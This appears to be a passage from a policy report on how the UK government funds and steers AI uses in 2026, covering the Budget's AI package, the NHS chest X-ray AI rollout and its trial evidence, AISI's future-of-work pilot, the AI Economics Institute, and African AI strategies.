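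The opposition's AI spokesman, Ben Spencer, replied that AI is "built by business, not Government", but he still wanted stronger cybersecurity and biosecurity, and an AI Security Institute with early access to new models. The two parties mostly agree about testing and defense and disagree about uses. This supports Narayan's description of the divide, but it doesn't show that his government is doing much to shape AI. John Redwood, a former Conservative minister, asked in *Spending on AI is not the same as using it well* what the government's aim was and which parts of the public sector would benefit most (Redwood).

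### What the October Budget pays for

John Healey, who had succeeded Reeves as chancellor, announced most of his AI package a few days before his Budget, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the industry trade body techUK, puts the final total at more than £700 million. The table leaves out the £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI).

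| Item | New money | Who decides what AI is used for |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million | Ministers, who want earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines and treatments |
| Cyber defense | £130 million | Ministers, who want AI to find weaknesses and defend networks |
| Public purchasing of new AI tools | £80 million | Departments set the problem and companies propose the tool |
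| Investment in British AI companies, and a chip design academy | About £80 million | Mostly the companies |
| Pathfinder Fund | £60 million | Government departments |
| Local partnerships | £30 million | Three mayoral authorities, all in Yorkshire |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years | Nobody, because the money pays for research |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15 million | Officials set the problem, starting with health, and competitors propose the tool |

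Nearly three fifths of the package goes to security, counting AISI's funding. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* described the package as largely geared towards defending against threats. Purchasing, the Pathfinder Fund, the local partnerships and the prize total £185 million, about a quarter of the package, and some of the purchasing is for defense.

The AI Biosecurity Lab is the clearest case of a government choosing a use. Ministers named a problem and founded an independent nonprofit to build AI to address it, much as supporters of defensive acceleration recommend. Faster vaccine development would also make better use of the few months that restricting a dangerous model can provide.

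OpenAI has promised the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help, according to the government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Together the two companies are offering up to twice the public money, but mostly as their own products. This gives the lab's scientists a reason to build on American models, which Washington could withdraw as it withdrew Fable 5. Agreements with Google DeepMind and the London company Basecamp Research make the lab less dependent on any one supplier, but of the four companies only Basecamp is not American-owned.

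The lab was also an easy choice, since hardly anyone objects to detecting outbreaks earlier and no large group of workers stands to lose their jobs. Public purchasing raises harder questions. In August the government opened the first competitions under a £100 million scheme, which the Budget added to. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, a department describes a problem, and companies with a working prototype apply. Officials and independent experts score the applications against published criteria. The winners can get some payment in advance, develop the tool with the department and keep the intellectual property.

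Only one of the first four competitions, on health, is about an everyday public service. The others cover efficient computing, military systems and the security of AI agents. The health competition is for systems that "automate workflows, coordinate care and support decision-making". Acemoglu and his co-authors would ask whether a winning tool takes over a nurse's tasks or helps her make decisions, but the competition is open to both. Officials say they want a better "staff experience" as well as higher productivity, which could favor tools that help nurses if the judges give staff experience weight.

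The Challenge Prize is closer to those economists' proposal for prize competitions. The Pathfinder Fund is harder to assess because techUK describes it only as money for work across government, and departments could spend it on almost any use.

The package gives private employers, who will make most of the decisions about AI and jobs, little reason to change what they buy. techUK points out that none of the money for growth helps with the upfront cost of adopting AI. The government's main attempt to influence employers' choices came in June, when it launched a Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize for organizations that use AI to raise productivity, train workers and create jobs. Judges will shortlist 50 businesses, and business school professors will write case studies of the top three, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*. The case studies may be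 useful, but a company that expects to save a large part of its wage bill is unlikely to change its plans to get on a shortlist.

### From a need to a national rollout

A government that wants to pick uses well could proceed in five steps:

1. Find a need. Officials start from a problem people have and work out what causes it.
2. Fund or buy a tool aimed at that cause, after checking that it is safe.
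3. Try it in place, with ordinary staff and ordinary equipment.
4. Measure the result that people care about, and compare it with places that lack the tool.
5. Expand the tool, change it or drop it, under a rule written before the results arrive.

Britain's official version is "Scan > Pilot > Scale", and it includes a promise to "quickly halt underperforming projects", according to the Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025). But it starts by looking for promising technologies rather than needs. Officials who start from a technology are likely to ask whether it works, but may not ask whether the task it speeds up was what held people back.

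Enough has been published about the National Health Service's (NHS) use of AI on chest X-rays to check it against the five steps. The NHS had a real need, because doctors in England often find lung cancer late and radiologists have more scans than they can read promptly. In July 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million fund to help 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts buy AI tools for chest scans.

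*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten regional networks as they bought these tools. Suppliers first had to meet the medicines regulator's requirements. Sixteen then bid, and two won all the contracts. Some members of the selection panels said they did not know enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Panels had to consider equity, but it generally did not change their choice, and some interviewees called that part "box-ticking". Buyers could have used that step to ask whether a tool works equally well for all patients, which people asked too late about pulse oximeters.

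Hospitals planned to start using the tools in December 2023, but the first did not start until May 2024. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using them. Doctors had to assess each scan themselves before looking at the AI's reading, a sensible precaution that also limits how much time the tools can save.

The strictest measurement came from a separate study, the LungIMPACT trial, which covered 93,326 X-rays at five trusts. An AI tool flagged abnormal scans so that a radiologist could read them sooner. The median wait for the radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to the UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. But the 558 patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with the tool and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nick Woznitza, who led the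 trial, said the delay lies in "everything that happens next", such as the appointment for a more detailed CT scan and the specialists' meeting.

On March 24, 2026, the hospital trust behind the trial announced that faster reading of scans had not led to faster diagnosis (UCLH, 2026). In June the government committed £20 million to putting this "proven technology" in every trust in England by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* mainly cited faster reading as evidence, with radiologists' average time to analyze scans in the most complex cases falling from eight days to four.

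In October the Treasury added that hospitals were identifying 11.5% more suspected lung cancers within 24 hours and that the average wait for a follow-up CT scan had fallen from 6.3 days to 5.6. The drop in waiting time is close to the trial's result for urgent CT scans, a median of six days against seven, which was also not statistically significant. The Treasury did not compare these hospitals with others that lacked the tool and gave no figure for time to diagnosis.

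The trial does not show that the rollout is a mistake, because it tested only whether AI can put scans in a better order, and the NHS also wants AI to provide a second check on them. In 53 of the cancer cases, the AI flagged an abnormality that the radiologist's report did not mention, and those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. If hospitals acted on such flags, some people might get treatment months earlier, but this is unproven and needs to be tested in another trial.

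The program has three gaps when measured against the five steps. Nobody published what result would have stopped the expansion. NHS England did not set up its own comparison group, although it could have drawn lots to decide which trusts went first. The rollout took more than a year anyway, so this need not have delayed any hospital much. When ministers announced the £20 million, they did not compare the tool with other ways to spend the money, such as more CT appointments, which the trial suggests are closer to the bottleneck. A second evaluation, described in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, covers costs and the experience of patients and staff, so officials may still be able to adjust the program before 2029.

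The NHS is being more careful with breast screening. Two specialists now check each woman's scan, and a £10 million trial will test whether one specialist using AI is enough for most images. Nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The X-ray expansion cost twice as much and went ahead without a trial. The higher standard makes sense for breast screening because the AI would replace a human reader, whereas the X-ray tools add a reader. An accelerationist could fairly object that the tool will be out of date by the time the results arrive.

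Other official figures need the same scrutiny. The Treasury says the tax authority's digital assistant held 6.3 million conversations in a year and freed "around 400 full-time equivalent work hours". Four hundred hours would be less than a quarter of a second per conversation, so officials presumably meant the working time of 400 people. The number of conversations also does not measure how many taxpayers got the right answer.

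### Measuring what AI does for workers

Officials who want to choose AI uses by their effect on workers need a different kind of measurement, which AISI and the government's new Future of Work Unit tried in a pilot study published in February 2026. The institute's *AI and the future of work* describes how they took four activities common to many jobs from a US government classification of work and turned each into a task that needs no specialist knowledge. They recruited 500 people online and gave about half of them, chosen at random, a leading language model from early 2025. The others worked without AI.

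The researchers recorded the quality of each person's work, how long it took, and the points scored per minute. In the table, "no clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Task | Quality with AI | Time with AI | Points per minute with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 22% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | 23% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
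| Organizing, planning and prioritizing work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for other people | No clear change | 42% less | 102% higher |
| All four together | 25% higher | No clear change | 61% higher |

AI helped most on tasks with a definite answer that could be found in data. The model made no measurable difference on the planning task, which asked for open-ended proposals about the future. The planning result is also the least reliable, because other AI systems graded the answers and agreed with human graders less closely on planning than on the other three tasks.

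AISI calls its estimates preliminary. If the researchers spread people evenly, each task had only about 60 people with AI and 60 without. Points per minute is also a crude measure, because a mediocre answer in five minutes counts the same as one twice as good in ten. The results came out when the model was about a year old, so they probably understate what workers could do with a current one.

The pilot measured tasks, not jobs, which is its biggest limit for this purpose. Like the early experiments that Noah Smith criticized, it doesn't show whether employers would hire more people or fewer. AISI plans to have AI agents do the same tasks with minimal human input. Comparing agents alone with people using AI would help officials more with steering, because they could see where a worker still adds something.

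The government has given the wider question to the AI Economics Institute, which it founded in June 2026 as a joint body of the Treasury and the technology department. Its chair is Simon Johnson, the economist who wrote *Power and Progress* with Acemoglu. In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) lists "the conditions for pro-worker AI" among its research questions, along with how AI changes wages, the tasks within jobs, and the split of income between workers and owners. It notes that most current estimates count the tasks AI might be able to do, but officials need evidence of how firms use it.

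More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on their use of AI, and the institute has a joint statement of collaboration with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). This data sharing depends on goodwill, as AISI's early access to models does, and companies may be slow to share figures that show them replacing staff. But the institute has a better fallback than AISI, because it also plans to explore what data it can use from the tax authority and the national statistics office. Payroll records would show job losses even if employers didn't want to discuss them.

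### One body or two

For a few months AISI both tested AI risks and housed the research arm of the Future of Work Unit. The unit's work then passed to the AI Economics Institute, while AISI kept the risk testing. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a pattern of separate institutions, outside existing departments, for different aspects of AI.

There are good reasons to keep the work together. The same ability can make a model both dangerous and useful, and AISI's staff already know how to get the best performance out of a model. They also see some models before release, so they could warn ministers which tasks the next generation will automate, while economists who study usage data can only find out afterwards. Ministers deciding how much risk to accept also need estimates of harm and benefit side by side.

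The case for two bodies is stronger than the case for one. A single body that both tested models and chose their uses would have a conflict of interest, and the economics of jobs is more openly political than whether a model can break into a network. If AISI had to rule on which companies' products are good for workers, those companies might hesitate to hand over their next models. Cooperation can provide most of the benefits of a single body, and the AI Economics Institute already plans to work with AISI on scenarios for how AI will develop.

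Two bodies are not enough, however, if neither can affect a decision. According to its founding document, the institute is "not a policy-setting body". The X-ray program already had a separate body to consider value, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE had pointed out gaps in the evidence, and NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* promised to address them by evaluating the tools in use, but ministers announced the national expansion anyway.

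A modest remedy would be to require departments to publish an assessment of an AI tool's results before spending money on expanding it. Ministers could still overrule the assessment, but they would have to explain why. Since July 2026 Britain has had an AI minister who attends Cabinet and a separate Minister for the Future of Work (IFOW, 2026), so Parliament could question at least two ministers.

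### India and Africa

Other governments have emphasized uses without first building testing capacity like Britain's. After the Safety Summit at Bletchley and the Action Summit in Paris, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summits' names shifted from preventing harm to getting results, though names are weak evidence of what governments do. Preparations for the Indian summit still included testing. Days before it, AISI published the international network's latest points of agreement and open questions on evaluations.

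African governments lean further towards opportunity. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union. It rates every strategy "high" for its emphasis on development. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy. On safety, it rates only Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies "high" and six of the thirteen "low".

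When these governments discuss risks, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and they pay little attention to concentrated power or to very capable systems that escape control. These findings rest on two readers' ratings of a small collection, and Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language. They also warn that public statements are a poor guide to what governments carry out. A country's strategy and speeches can also differ widely. Ethiopia's strategy received a "medium-high" rating on safety, and its speeches received a "low" one.

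One explanation is that safety is a luxury for a country short of doctors and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only partly right, because some of the harms are already happening. Altered audio clips helped stir up ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election. Their argument is convincing for harms of that kind, which a national regulator can act on, but less so for testing frontier models, because an African government that found a dangerous ability in one would have no say over its release.

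A strategy that promises growth from AI in general also leaves the choice of uses to the companies that sell the tools, most of which are foreign. These governments therefore face the same complaint that critics make about Britain and America, as well as the opposite one, that they have done little to test for danger.

Few of them could afford two specialized institutes, and relying on other countries' results has limits. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions, partly because Africa has so many languages. Kenya, the only African member of the international testing network, could ask for tests in African languages. These would help people choosing a tool for a clinic as much as people checking it for danger.
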